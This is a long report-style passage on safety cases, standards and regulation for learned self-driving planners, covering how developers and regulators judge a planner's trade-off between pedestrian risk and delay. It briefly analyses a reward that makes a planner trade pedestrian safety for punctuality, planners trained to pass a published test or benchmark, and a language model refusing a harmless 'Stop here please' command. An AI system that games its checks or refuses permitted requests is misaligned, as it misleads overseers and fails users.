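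Many authors draw this structure in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). A goal is a claim, a strategy explains how lower goals support a higher one, and a solution is an item of evidence. For the left turn, the goal might be "the planner leaves oncoming cars a safe gap". The strategy might be to argue separately for each type of junction, and the results of a gap test would be one solution.

*The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) notes that safety case arguments are usually inductive, so true premises support the conclusion without proving it. A planner that passes 3,000 gap tests may still fail at a junction nobody tested. Safety case authors therefore need to look for reasons why a claim might be false. Assurance 2.0, a newer method, calls these reasons defeaters. Authors must refute each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk. *A Scalable Framework for Safety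 Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Wayve's end-to-end driving system.

Developers also attach safety performance indicators to claims. These can show, often after release, that a claim may be false despite the evidence that supported it before release. Lagging indicators, such as crashes and near misses, measure harm or near harm directly. Developers can measure leading indicators, such as perception failures, earlier and use them to predict harm.

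### Which standards reach the planner's objective

Four documents shape most safety cases for automated cars. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) describes as including systematic faults and random hardware faults. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as built but have inadequate perception, decisions or specifications. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), better known as ISO/PAS 8800, extends both standards to AI components. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, contains criteria for judging a whole safety case.

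| Document | What developers have to provide | Does it reach the planner's objective? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Analysis and tests of malfunctions, and a safety case that compiles the results | Hardly. A planner that takes short gaps because it learned to do so is not malfunctioning |
| ISO 21448 | Analysis of the situations that expose weaknesses, and criteria for acceptable risk | Partly. A short gap counts as a weakness once somebody has stated the intended gap |
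| ISO/PAS 8800 | An assurance argument for the AI component, with requirements, data checks, tests and measures during operation | Most directly, but only in a few short passages |
| UL 4600 | A complete safety case, a hazard log, safety performance indicators and an independent assessment | Indirectly. Developers have to validate learned functions, but they choose the acceptable risk |

*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) reports that, under the definition of "value alignment" in ISO/PAS 8800, an AI system should act in line with what people value and with "the expected human intent of the system". That comes close to requiring the revealed trade-off to match the intended one. The suggested methods are adversarial testing, ethical frameworks, value specification, reward modelling and robustness testing. A developer could file a reward audit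 and a gap test under these headings, but would find little guidance on what result is good enough.

According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), developers who follow ISO/PAS 8800 start with the assurance argument and safety requirements, then develop the data and model. ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover hazard analysis. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already divided the vehicle's risk limit into testable targets for the AI component. An end-to-end planner does most of the driving, so a target for it is nearly as hard to set as one for the whole vehicle.

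Planners that learn from rewards face a further gap. The part of ISO/PAS 8800 on deriving requirements for machine learning covers supervised learning, including imitation learning, but not reinforcement learning. ISO now lists the document as due for revision, so this may change.

UL 4600 leaves the developer to set the acceptable level of risk. UL's *Intent and key principles* explains that the standard does not specify that level, pass/fail criteria for safety, or requirements for the ethical aspects of a product's behaviour. Those aspects surely include how much danger a pedestrian should bear to save a passenger five seconds. An assessor can use UL 4600 to object that a developer has not justified its risk limit, but the standard contains no figure that would show the limit is too loose.

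Feakins and colleagues, from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, tried to write a value alignment argument for Talk2Drive, a system in which a language model turns a driver's spoken request into a driving command. They divided the claim into choosing a suitable model, evaluating it and adding guardrails. They marked parts of the argument diagram as incomplete, including the safety monitor, because nobody had established how the monitor would work. Showing these gaps makes the diagram more useful than one that looks finished. In their tests of 30 commands on four models, one older model responded to "Stop here please" by refusing to help. The sample is small, and an end-to-end planner need not take spoken commands.

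The available evidence for such arguments is also limited. Guan and colleagues found that public evidence on end-to-end planners consists mostly of benchmark results, and that formal verification of these planners is much less developed.

### Waymo's criteria

Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* distinguishes the company's safety framework, the methods and decision procedures Waymo uses every day, from its safety case, which documents them and tests whether they are sound. Data from the road then show whether Waymo's predictions were right. The twelve readiness criteria published by Favarò and colleagues form the main branches of the case. One is impeded progress, and the other eleven fall roughly into three groups.

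| Group | Criterion | What Waymo assesses |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | System safety | Hazards from malfunctions, design weaknesses and foreseeable misuse |
| | Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack is and how much harm it could do |
| | Verification and validation | Which requirements have passed their tests, and the risk from those that have not |
| Driving | Collision avoidance testing | Responses to conflicts that others start, compared with a reference driver such as NIEON |
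| | Predicted collision risk | Expected crash rates by severity, compared with human drivers and earlier releases |
| | Rules of the road | Scores in test scenarios and rates of violations |
| | Vulnerable road users | Notable events with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, drawn from all the criteria |
| | High-severity assessment | Performance in scenarios that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
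| Known problems | Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible harm from each reported bug |
| | Risk management | Gaps between intended and expected behaviour, with deadlines for the serious ones |
| | Field safety | New risks in the live fleet, and whether to suspend service |

Risk management is the closest thing to a check on the planner's objective because it compares what the car should do with what it does. Waymo ranks the gaps between the two by the likelihood and severity of the harm they could cause. If a planner accepts slightly more pedestrian risk than intended at every crossing, that gap might therefore rank low on any single street, even though the total risk across a large fleet matters. The separate review of vulnerable road users could catch this if someone adds up the small risks.

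### Who approves a release

Three groups of people decide whether a release is ready:

1. **Methodology owners** each run one of the methods. They recommend its targets and write a report on the new release.
2. **The Safety Framework Steering Committee**, made up of senior leaders from across the company, reviews these reports. It formalises the guidance on targets and drafts a recommendation.
3. **The Safety Board** approves both the targets and the release.

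The board can also attach conditions, such as narrowing the ODD, rolling out the release gradually, capping the fleet's mileage or shifting more of the miles to cities where Waymo has better evidence. These are sensible ways to deal with uncertainty, but they have different effects. Halving the mileage, for example, roughly halves the expected number of crashes but does not reduce the risk to a pedestrian who crosses in front of the car.

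Waymo sets or reconfirms its targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to change them after seeing the results, but it does not publish the targets. Favarò and colleagues say that industry and regulators need to agree on which measures to use before they agree on minimum values. That is a reason not to propose an industry standard yet, but it doesn't explain why Waymo can't publish its own current targets.

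As with strandings and collisions, the board weighs all twelve criteria by judgement. None formally outranks another, although single events have blocked releases. Waymo says this is because nobody can yet combine risks from such different sources into one figure. That is probably true, and a false total would be worse than an honest judgement. But with this approach, two boards could read the same twelve reports, follow the same procedure and reach opposite decisions about a release that saves time and slightly increases pedestrian risk. An outsider would need the board's reasons, as well as its targets, to know what trade-off it had approved.

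### Aurora's public framework

Aurora has published more of its argument. Its Safety Case Framework starts from the claim that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads, and divides it into five principles:

- **Proficient:** the vehicle is acceptably safe in normal driving.
- **Fail-safe:** it is acceptably safe when something breaks.
- **Continuously improving:** Aurora finds and resolves problems that could affect safety.
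- **Resilient:** the vehicle copes with foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events.
- **Trustworthy:** the public can have confidence in the company as well as the vehicle.

Wagner and Carlan report that Aurora has released the first four levels of this structure in GSN. The company builds a separate safety case for each use by selecting from the framework. With an operator on board, the case includes claims about hiring and training operators. For driverless operation, Aurora removes those claims and adds others, such as the vehicle's ability to reach a safe state by itself after a fault. Each claim has one owner, who must make sure the evidence is complete.

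Aurora therefore discloses more of its claims than Waymo does, but less about how it makes a final decision, while Waymo describes its criteria and the people who apply them. Neither account includes the evidence or targets for a specific release. A learned planner's trade-off would presumably come under Aurora's "proficient" claim. Aurora words its claims broadly so that they stay valid as methods change, which means "acceptably safe" could cover a planner that waits 4 seconds for a pedestrian or one that waits 12.

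### Safety case patterns for vision-language-action systems

Planners that accept instructions in words need additional claims. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) wrote a partial safety case for SimLingo, a vision-language-action system that drives in the CARLA simulator using a camera. They began with a standard hazard analysis, a method for identifying how each function could fail in each situation and rating the severity, likelihood and controllability of the result. They listed five functions and nine situations, such as changing lanes, overtaking and reversing.

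This analysis produced two reusable GSN patterns. One supports the claim that the system rejects dangerous instructions, and the other supports the claim that it accepts safe ones. For example, if a passenger says "turn left now", the car should refuse when a van is close and turn when the road is clear.

Pairing the rejection claim with an acceptance claim is useful because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the rejection claim. Ordinary hazard analysis covers only what might go wrong, so the team added "safe events", which describe what should happen when the car accepts a reasonable instruction. They included acceptance partly because SimLingo must reach its destination without collecting too many penalty points. That reason is enough in a simulator, but a developer would need a better explanation of why progress matters on a public road.

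Neither pattern sets the boundary between safe and dangerous instructions. Yu and colleagues recognise that an instruction's safety depends on its context, and they want each case explicitly labelled "safe" or "dangerous". But "turn left now" becomes gradually safer as the gap in traffic grows from 3 seconds to 8, so someone would have to use the intended trade-off to decide where the label changes.

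The case is also limited to CARLA, where other vehicles and pedestrians behave randomly, and its evidence comes from SimLingo's own documents and outputs. Yu and colleagues describe no new tests of how often SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions or accepts safe ones. They leave ambiguous and adversarial instructions, conflicts between inputs, uncertainty, explainability and ethical decisions to later work, and plan to try the method on other systems. Their patterns are a good template for claims about instructions, but they don't cover the learned objectives that guide the planner when it has no instructions.

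### A worked fragment

Consider the claim "the planner does not trade pedestrian risk for time beyond the stated limit". Suppose the car is turning left and a pedestrian is about to cross the road it will enter. The car can go first or wait 5 seconds. The figures below are invented.

The stated limit is an added collision risk of 1 in 10 million for each second saved. Going first saves 5 seconds, so the added risk must be at most 1 in 2 million. The developer estimates that a 4-second gap meets this limit. Since no learned planner will be perfect, the developer requires the planner to go at fewer than 1 in 1,000 gaps of 3 seconds.

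| Sub-claim | Evidence | A finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| **Specification:** the limit reflects what the developer is prepared to accept, and a 4-second gap meets it | A signed justification and a calculation of the risk at each gap | At the planned fleet size, the limit allows more collisions than the Safety Board meant to accept |
| **Training signal:** the reward does not favour exceeding the limit | An audit of every term in the reward | A bonus for punctuality outweighs the added risk |
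| **Tests:** the planner keeps to the gap | 3,000 varied runs at 3 seconds in which it never goes | It often goes at 3 seconds when another car has just turned |
| **Monitoring:** the developer would notice a breach on the road | Weekly counts of short gaps that cars accepted | Reviewers find short gaps in raw video that are missing from the counts |

The specification can set a per-turn risk limit that allows more collisions a year than the board intended. If the fleet makes 100,000 such turns a week, each at exactly the limit, it will hit 2.6 pedestrians a year on average. If the board meant to accept no more than one a year, it has approved the wrong limit, and every later test will measure the planner against it.

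The estimate for the 4-second gap is another weak point. Confirming a risk of 1 in 2 million by simulation would take 6 million runs without a collision. A developer might instead use a fault tree, which Wagner and Carlan recommend for combining the causes of a hazard. Suppose a collision requires the car to clear the crossing too slowly (1 in 1,000) and the pedestrian not to stop (1 in 2,000). If these are independent, the risk is 1 in 2 million. But if both happen only in rain, and it rains a tenth of the time, the average risk is 1 in 200,000, ten times the estimate.

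Suppose the training reward deducts 0.01 points for each second of delay and 100,000 points for hitting a pedestrian. The ratio of these penalties is exactly the permitted risk of 1 in 10 million per second. Suppose an engineer also adds 1 point for arriving on schedule. If a five-second wait would make the car late, going first is worth 1.05 points, so it has the higher expected reward whenever the added risk of hitting a pedestrian is below about 1 in 95,000. That threshold is about 20 times the permitted risk for a five-second wait, which is 1 in 2 million.

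Such a finding would remove the main reason to expect good behaviour in places nobody has tested. It would not prove that the planner drives badly, since a planner can behave better than its reward requires. The tests need to run with the guard switched off, or they may show only that the guard stops the planner from taking short gaps. If adding a car that turns just ahead makes the planner go in 40 of 500 runs, the 3,000 clean runs were not varied enough.

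Monitoring can quickly show whether a planner exceeds the permitted error rate, if the counts are accurate. With 2,000 pedestrians a week at a 3-second gap, a planner at that rate would go before the pedestrian about twice. If a new release did so 20 times, the developer would know within a week. But a count based on the planner's own perception leaves out every pedestrian the car failed to see, so someone has to check it against raw video.

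### Whether authors can judge their own case

People who set out to show that a car is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Waymo's *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges this criticism, citing the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. A related concern is that companies write the safety case after making the main decisions and include only what favours them.

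Waymo's first response is to publish its method, so that outsiders can object before they see a conclusion. It also has certified safety experts write the case instead of the people who own the methods it describes. The methodology owners check the case for accuracy, and a third internal reviewer looks for bias. This is better than having the planner's engineers write their own report. But all three work for a company that wants to launch, and the methodology owners both recommend targets and report on whether a release meets them.

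Assurance 2.0 tackles confirmation bias by requiring authors to search for defeaters. Chen and colleagues still list confirmation bias and the practical handling of defeaters among the method's unresolved problems. Their worksheet template for Wayve, for example, has columns for claims, evidence and checks on that evidence, but none for defeaters.

The same case shows how a safety case can become paperwork. The full structure has at least 150 parts, and the published examples concern requirements, staff and procedures. For the claim that the right people are planning the tests, the evidence is their CVs and a report that checks their qualifications. A developer could complete all of these parts without finding out how its planner weighs a pedestrian's safety against a few seconds of delay, although competent staff and documents that an auditor can trace do matter.

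Beuse and Lieu fear that legally requiring a safety case would make this worse by turning an honest self-examination into a "check-the-box exercise". They want companies to share their cases voluntarily instead. Their concern is reasonable, but Aurora has an interest in avoiding a mandate, and a company with a weak case has little reason to share it.

Wagner and Carlan propose "live" safety cases, in which the evidence is updated with current data and indicators flag claims that may have become false. They warn that an outdated case creates a false sense of safety. A live case is harder to neglect, but they accept that building one takes considerable work and that companies still need a process for deciding what to do when an indicator fails. Their employer, Edge Case Research, has tools and a catalogue of indicators for this purpose, so it has a commercial interest in the idea.

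Independent assessment is the most direct answer to the objection that developers are marking their own work. However, *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide last updated in 2021 by a principal contributor to the standard, explains that the independent assessor need not come from outside the company. The assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable, while experts on the development team judge its technical substance. The standard's second edition, published in 2022, gave the assessor a more substantive role.

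The developer also doesn't have to publish anything. Philip Koopman, who helped write the standard, encourages companies to use an outside assessor. But when the assessor signs off, "the only people that know about it are the people in the room", he told Mobility Engineering Technology (*Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*).

Even an outside assessor may miss a bad trade-off if their job is only to check that every claim has evidence. A developer could test this by giving assessors a safety case for a planner with a known fault, such as the punctuality bonus above, and counting how many find the fault.

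## How regulators judge the case

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum that sets vehicle standards adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems. Both require the manufacturer to make a safety case, which an authority or its assessor reviews. Their technical requirements match, but they belong to different treaties and have different legal force, according to the law firm Covington's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (Inside Global Tech, 2026).

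| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Parties include | EU, Japan, South Korea | United States, China, Canada |
| Legal force | Binds the countries that apply it, which recognise one another's approvals | A template that each country decides whether to put into its own law |
| Who reviews the safety case | A type approval authority | An assessor designated under national rules |

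News reports gave different dates for when the UN Regulation takes effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* put it at roughly a month after the vote. A UN official told AFP that he expected January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The legal notice supports the later date. The United Nations (2026) sent the text to the treaty's parties on 30 July and gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation counts as adopted and enters into force at the end of that period, which should be around 30 January 2027. Stopping it would take objections from 13 of the 62 parties, and the June vote was unanimous.

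The Global Technical Regulation has no such date. It joined the treaty's register on 24 June, with three abstentions, according to *ADS* (2026) from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum. It doesn't bind manufacturers until a country writes it into national law. The *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, says that each party should start that process and that one that can't incorporate the rules has to explain why in writing.

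### What an authority examines

An authority applying the rules looks at five things:

1. **The safety management system** is the company's organisation for managing safety from design to retirement. For a learned planner, an auditor might ask who can change a reward weight and who has to approve the change.
2. **The test methods** have to combine simulation, track tests and road tests. The authority judges whether the simulator is credible enough for the claims that rest on it.
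3. **The safety case** has to show that the system poses no unreasonable risk.
4. **Confirmatory tests** let the authority check some of the claims for itself. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that authorities may also demand demonstrations, audits or further testing.
5. **In-service reporting** obliges the manufacturer to monitor its vehicles after launch and tell the authority about significant safety events.

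The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and in-service reporting than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (UNECE, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026).

For the left turn, a manufacturer might claim that its planner leaves a gap of at least 6 seconds to oncoming cars. The authority could read the gap tests, examine the simulator and stage a few turns on a track, but someone would still have to justify the 6-second threshold. The vehicle must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Under a proposed amendment to UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply that standard. The amendment states that no single approach is presumed better than another.

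This gives manufacturers a lot of discretion. In the following-distance formula described earlier, changing only the response time could almost double the required gap. Two companies could defend reference drivers whose required gaps differ by that much, and an authority would have to decide in each case whether the explanation was good enough.

Authorities may also differ in how they check a requirement. In a September 2026 paper, three months after Regulation No. 185 was adopted, the UK pointed out that some of the regulation's requirements have no matching assessment provision, and that some assessment provisions have no matching requirement. The UK asked whether to align, simplify or remove the assessment section, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle regulation.

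### Whether the rules cover training objectives

The UN rules appear to contain no requirements specific to machine learning or training objectives. *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026) describes them as technology-neutral and performance-based. UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) covers subjects including simulation, safety cases and confirmatory tests, but its published outline has no entry for learned planners, training data or rewards.

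The best evidence that the text has no requirements specific to end-to-end systems is a Japanese paper from October 2026. Japan proposed that the drafting group first identify the problems these systems raise, then discuss them, including possible requirements, and only then consider amendments. That order would make little sense if the text already contained such requirements. GlobalAutoRegs lists Japan's concerns as limited visibility into how the network decides, poor reproducibility, and difficulty in finding root causes after an accident. All three are about explaining decisions, and a perfectly reproducible network could still accept gaps in traffic that are too short.

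Any change will be slow. End-to-end systems are on the agenda for the group's meeting in The Hague on 7–11 December, but the group has until January 2029 to deliver draft amendments. The guidance may come to a vote in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

A separate UN group is writing a reference document on AI in vehicles and has asked for time until June 2027, according to UNECE's *AI informal group status report to WP.29*. An early draft, UNECE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), covers end-to-end systems and lists risks such as black-box behaviour, poorly defined intended use and limited test coverage. It gives examples of practices for managing these risks but sets no requirements.

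The Netherlands wants to regulate AI through company processes. Its proposed AI management system would cover data, model development, validation and change control, without requiring special AI tests or a new approval for every model update. This is practical because an authority could hardly re-examine a planner that changes every month. But an auditor could confirm that a company signed off a new reward term without anyone at the authority working out what the term rewards. The UN group's own description of AI in vehicles is stricter about updates. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it treats a retrained system as a new version that must be validated, verified and assessed again.

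### One planner, three routes

The developer of the planner in the gap test intended it to take gaps of 6 seconds or more, but the planner's 50% point is 4.6 seconds. At that gap, the hypothetical collision risk is 1 in 5,000 turns instead of 1 in 50,000. In this example, the developer hasn't noticed the discrepancy.

| | Great Britain | California | US federal government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission needed before launch | Type approval, then authorisation as a self-driving vehicle | Permits for testing with a driver, driverless testing and deployment | None specific to the driving system |
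| Main evidence | The safety case, audits and tests, judged against a careful and competent driver | 50,000 test miles in each testing phase for light vehicles, and a safety case | The manufacturer's own certificate that the vehicle meets federal standards |
| Likeliest way to find the short gaps | A tester varies the gap | A safety driver keeps taking over | Someone investigates crashes |

The American columns apply together. A robotaxi in San Francisco has to satisfy both the state and the federal government. Broadly, the state regulates how a vehicle operates, and the federal government regulates how it is built.

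**Great Britain** separates approval of the vehicle from permission for it to drive itself. The first step, type approval, could include an approval granted by a foreign authority under Regulation No. 185. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the Secretary of State then decides whether the vehicle can drive itself "safely and legally". The Act defines "safely" as driving to an acceptably safe standard and "legally" as driving with an acceptably low risk of traffic infractions. The authorisation specifies where and in what circumstances the vehicle may drive itself, and makes a named company responsible for how it drives.

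At the second stage, British officials could catch something that a foreign authority missed. They would compare the short-gap planner with a careful and competent driver, but the draft safety principles set no minimum gap. The outcome would therefore depend on whether an official asked for the gap data and thought 4.6 seconds was too short. The Act also makes it an offence to give false safety information or withhold information the law requires, which should discourage a company that has noticed the short gaps from leaving them out.

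**California** requires evidence that anyone can count. If the car makes one such turn every 10 miles, 50,000 miles contain 5,000 turns. Without a safety driver, the short-gap planner would have one collision on average over those turns and a 37% chance of having none, compared with a 90% chance for a planner that kept to 6 seconds. A driverless phase without collisions is therefore only about 2.5 times as likely with the better planner. In the first phase, the safety driver would prevent most of the collisions, so the useful evidence would be the driver's takeovers. The state no longer collects data on takeovers unless something malfunctioned.

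The mileage rule is better at screening out planners that are plainly unready. A fleet that matched Waymo's benchmark for human drivers, 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, would have an 83% chance of covering 50,000 miles without an injury crash. A planner with twenty times that crash rate would have about a 2% chance. For planners between those two rates, California depends on its safety case requirement, which involves the same kind of judgement as the UN rules.

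**The US federal government** relies on self-certification. A manufacturer declares that its vehicle meets the federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, and sells it without prior approval. No federal safety rule for automated driving was in force in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. NHTSA can investigate vehicles on the road and force a recall if it finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. Cruise's 2022 recall over left turns went through this system.

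Before launch, nothing in the federal process would reveal the short gaps. After launch, how soon they are detected depends on how much the fleet drives. At 20 left-turn collisions per million miles, a fleet covering a million miles a week would produce a pattern within days, while a fleet of ten cars might take months to have a second crash. Self-certification lets developers launch and improve quickly and makes them clearly responsible, but the evidence of a problem comes from crashes involving other road users.

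NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and validation. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the comment period runs until 31 July 2027 and may be extended. The United States also voted for the Global Technical Regulation, so it could use that text for a binding rule.

### China's mandatory standard

China has moved faster than the UN treaties require. On 30 July 2026 it published GB 44721-2026, its first mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the standard applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028. Under the standard, according to the industry ministry's announcement in Legal Daily's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026), a system must drive at least as safely as a qualified and attentive driver, and must not create unreasonable risk for its users or anyone else on the road.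 Manufacturers must also run simulation, track and road tests.

China's delegate told the UN working party in January that the national rules build on the draft Global Technical Regulation but add more detailed provisions. IGARR's *China* (2026), written before final publication, lists both an assessment of the safety case and conformity tests. For example, if the driver of a Level 3 car fails to take over, the car must be able to change lanes and must aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. It may stop in its lane only if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. An authority can stage that situation and check the car's response, whereas "no unreasonable risk" is much harder to test. The standard is still closer to the UN model than to a driving test with fixed marks, because its comparison with an attentive driver also needs interpreting.

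### What an assessor can see of a learned objective

An assessor under any of these systems can learn about a planner's objective from at most three sources: the company's documents, the planner's behaviour in tests, and the reward and training data themselves.

Regulators start with the developer's documents, which record what the company believes. If the developer of the short-gap planner never measured its 50% point, it will report the intended 6 seconds in the safety case in good faith. An assessor who checks that every claim has evidence may find a test report with no failures, because the developer tested only at 3 and 8 seconds.

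Behaviour is harder to misjudge, but a small test can miss a lot. Suppose the authority stages ten turns with a van 3 seconds away and fails any car that goes ahead of the van even once. The short-gap planner goes in 4% of such runs, so it has about a 66% chance of passing. With the van 4 seconds away, it goes in 23% of runs, and its chance of passing falls to 7%. The result therefore depends largely on which gap the authority chooses. Sixty runs spread over several gaps would be enough to decide the case, but a track day may not allow time for them, so the authority would need either the developer's simulator or its own.

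Access to the reward helps mainly because the assessor can use it to decide what to test. The planner in the worked safety case, for example, gets a bonus for arriving on schedule. If its inputs include the schedule, it may wait for pedestrians whenever it has time to spare, and so pass every ordinary test. An assessor who has read the reward knows to repeat the tests with the car running late, which another assessor would think of only by luck.

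The reward cannot replace the tests, though, because networks trained on the same reward can drive very differently, as Isele and colleagues found. An assessor should use the reward to find suspicious incentives, the data to see which habits the planner could have copied, and the tests to find out what it learned. Instead of watching a million recorded turns, the assessor can plot the gaps that human drivers accepted in them, which would show whether the 4.6 seconds came from those drivers.

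The published outlines of the UN rules don't list the reward or the training data among the evidence a manufacturer must submit. An authority could presumably ask for them during an audit, but it would need people who know what to look for. When the UK and Germany proposed the UN's AI group in 2025, they argued that approval authorities "lack a frame of reference" for auditing AI development, as UNECE's *AI* (2025) records. A year later, Sweden's delegate was still asking for clarity on how authorities should assess the use of AI.

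A carmaker applying for vehicle approval may not have the reward either, if it bought the planner from a company such as Wayve or Nvidia and did not control the training. The UK and its vehicle approval agency have raised the possibility of approving an automated driving system as a separate unit, so that the supplier would deal with the authority directly. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of their paper, they expect this to bring independent audits and fewer repeated assessments, but warn that companies might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear. Direct access to the supplier seems worth those risks for checking objectives, since the supplier's engineers are the ones who can explain why a reward term is there.

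### Fixed tests or case-by-case judgement

Mutual recognition gives supporters of pass/fail tests their best argument. Under the 1958 Agreement, a car approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. The regulation's competence requirements apply to the authority that grants an approval but not to those that accept it, as the British delegate told a Swiss colleague. Every country therefore depends on the judgement of the weakest authority that grants approvals.

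If ten authorities each have an independent 90% chance of rejecting a bad planner, a developer that applies to all ten has a 65% chance of getting at least one approval. This overstates the risk, because authorities can tell one another about refusals and would often spot the same fault. But developers would gain much less from applying to several authorities if there were a fixed test and pass mark. Small developers would also know in advance what they had to achieve, and the public could check the result.

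Defenders of judgement can reply that a published test becomes a training target. If the test has a van 3 seconds away, a developer can train a planner that refuses gaps of 3 seconds and takes gaps of 3.5. This can also happen unintentionally. Several planners trained on the NAVSIM score got worse at things the score didn't measure, and far more money would depend on a regulator's test than on a benchmark.

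Fixed thresholds also make mistakes on real traffic. The European Commission tested simple danger measures on American driving records with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Its paper, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, reports an area under the curve of 0.883 for distance to the vehicle ahead and 0.832 for time to collision. The first figure means that, measured by distance, a random crash scores as more dangerous than a random stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. The distance measure is therefore useful for monitoring a fleet, but a pass mark based on it would fail some good driving and pass some bad driving.

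Even regulators who use tests have found them insufficient. An EU regulation on fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, supplements its performance tests with manufacturers' documentation, citing the complexity of these systems. Industry has its own motive for preferring the newer approach. According to UNECE, the associations of carmakers and suppliers welcomed the UN rules partly for "maintaining flexibility for innovation". Authorities have to police how manufacturers use that flexibility. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the international motoring federation FIA, calls the rules a beginning and not the definitive validation of the technology.

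The two sides are partly arguing about different questions. One is whether 6 seconds is the right gap at a busy junction, which needs judgement because it depends on the road, the traffic and how much delay people will accept. The other is whether a planner keeps to the 6 seconds its developer has stated, which an authority could measure and set a pass mark for. The authority could require every applicant to state its intended gap, then measure the planner's 50% point at undisclosed, randomly chosen junctions and vehicle speeds. A developer could train for that test only by teaching the planner to keep the gap across the whole range of junctions and speeds.

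The short-gap planner would fail within about sixty runs. A planner whose developer had openly stated a 4.6-second gap would pass, and the authority would then have to decide whether to accept one collision in every 5,000 turns.

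## Monitoring the deployed planner and correcting it

Some faults are too rare to appear before launch, however good the safety case is. Once the fleet is driving, the developer has to notice these faults, find their causes, change the planner and check that the change hasn't created new faults. Regulators' files on this work are also the best public record of how planners get the trade-off wrong.

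### From rollout to retraining

Waymo rolls out each release in stages, across its fleet and within each city, following a plan set in advance. Favarò and colleagues explain that extra monitoring during this period shows whether the cars drive as Waymo predicted when it approved the release. Mileage limits reduce the harm if the cars do not.

A slow rollout also delays discovery. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new release wrongly drives away from one stopped school bus in 100, and that a car meets a stopped bus every 2,000 miles, so the release makes one error per 200,000 miles on average. If the release starts with 100,000 miles a week, the developer has a 39% chance of seeing an error in the first week and a 78% chance within three weeks. At 2 million miles a week, the fleet would make about ten errors in the first week. In a July rollout, the error would not appear because schools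 are closed.

Waymo's Critic searches the fleet's driving for bad behaviour, and passengers and local people also report problems. Errors around school buses are easy to miss because a car that leaves too early with no child nearby doesn't crash, brake hard or block the road. The monitoring software detects these errors only if someone has given it the rule for school buses.

Engineers then sort the reports by the worst plausible harm, the root cause, the effect on the rest of the system and whether the problem is new. They set a deadline for any risk that stays above "very low" after they have tried to reduce it. If the problem can't wait, the field safety team can have part or all of the service suspended. Otherwise, according to Waymo, automatic labelling tools categorise the relevant recordings and the company retrains its models, which then go through the usual simulation and safety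 review.

If the fault is a safety defect, American law also requires a recall. Waymo owns its cars and updates them itself, so they sometimes have the fix weeks before Waymo files the recall report with NHTSA.

### Why a fix can break something else

A network uses the same weights in many situations. Suppose engineers retrain a planner to wait for school buses, moving the weights a small step $\eta$ in the direction that reduces the error $L_{\text{bus}}$. The effect on its error in some other situation is roughly

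$$\Delta L_{\text{other}} \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{bus}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{other}}$$

where $\nabla$ marks the direction in which each error grows fastest. If the two directions are similar, both behaviours improve. If they are opposed, fixing one makes the other worse.

Suppose a toy planner waits when a score exceeds 1, and flashing lights and an extended stop arm each add 0.4. A school bus scores 0.8, so the car wrongly drives on. A recovery lorry with flashing lights scores 0.4, so the car correctly goes around it. Engineers then train the planner on more school buses, but in some of the recordings a parked van hides the stop arm. To wait in those scenes, the planner has to learn a value above 1 for flashing lights, which also makes it wait behind every recovery lorry with flashing lights. A real network could use the colour of the bus instead, but engineers can't be sure in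 advance which cue it will learn.

Developers can reduce this interference by mixing old examples into the new training data. They can also leave the network unchanged and add a rule to the runtime guard, although the planner will then keep proposing the bad path.

Regression testing means running the old and new releases on the same scenarios and comparing the results scenario by scenario. Suppose the old release fails 100 of 10,000 scenarios and the new one fails 90, having fixed 40 failures and introduced 30. The net gain of 10 is only slightly larger than the typical random variation, which is about $\sqrt{70}$, or 8, when 70 results change. Engineers should rerun the 30 new failures to remove flukes and then examine the rest individually, because one of them could show that the car no longer waits for buses.

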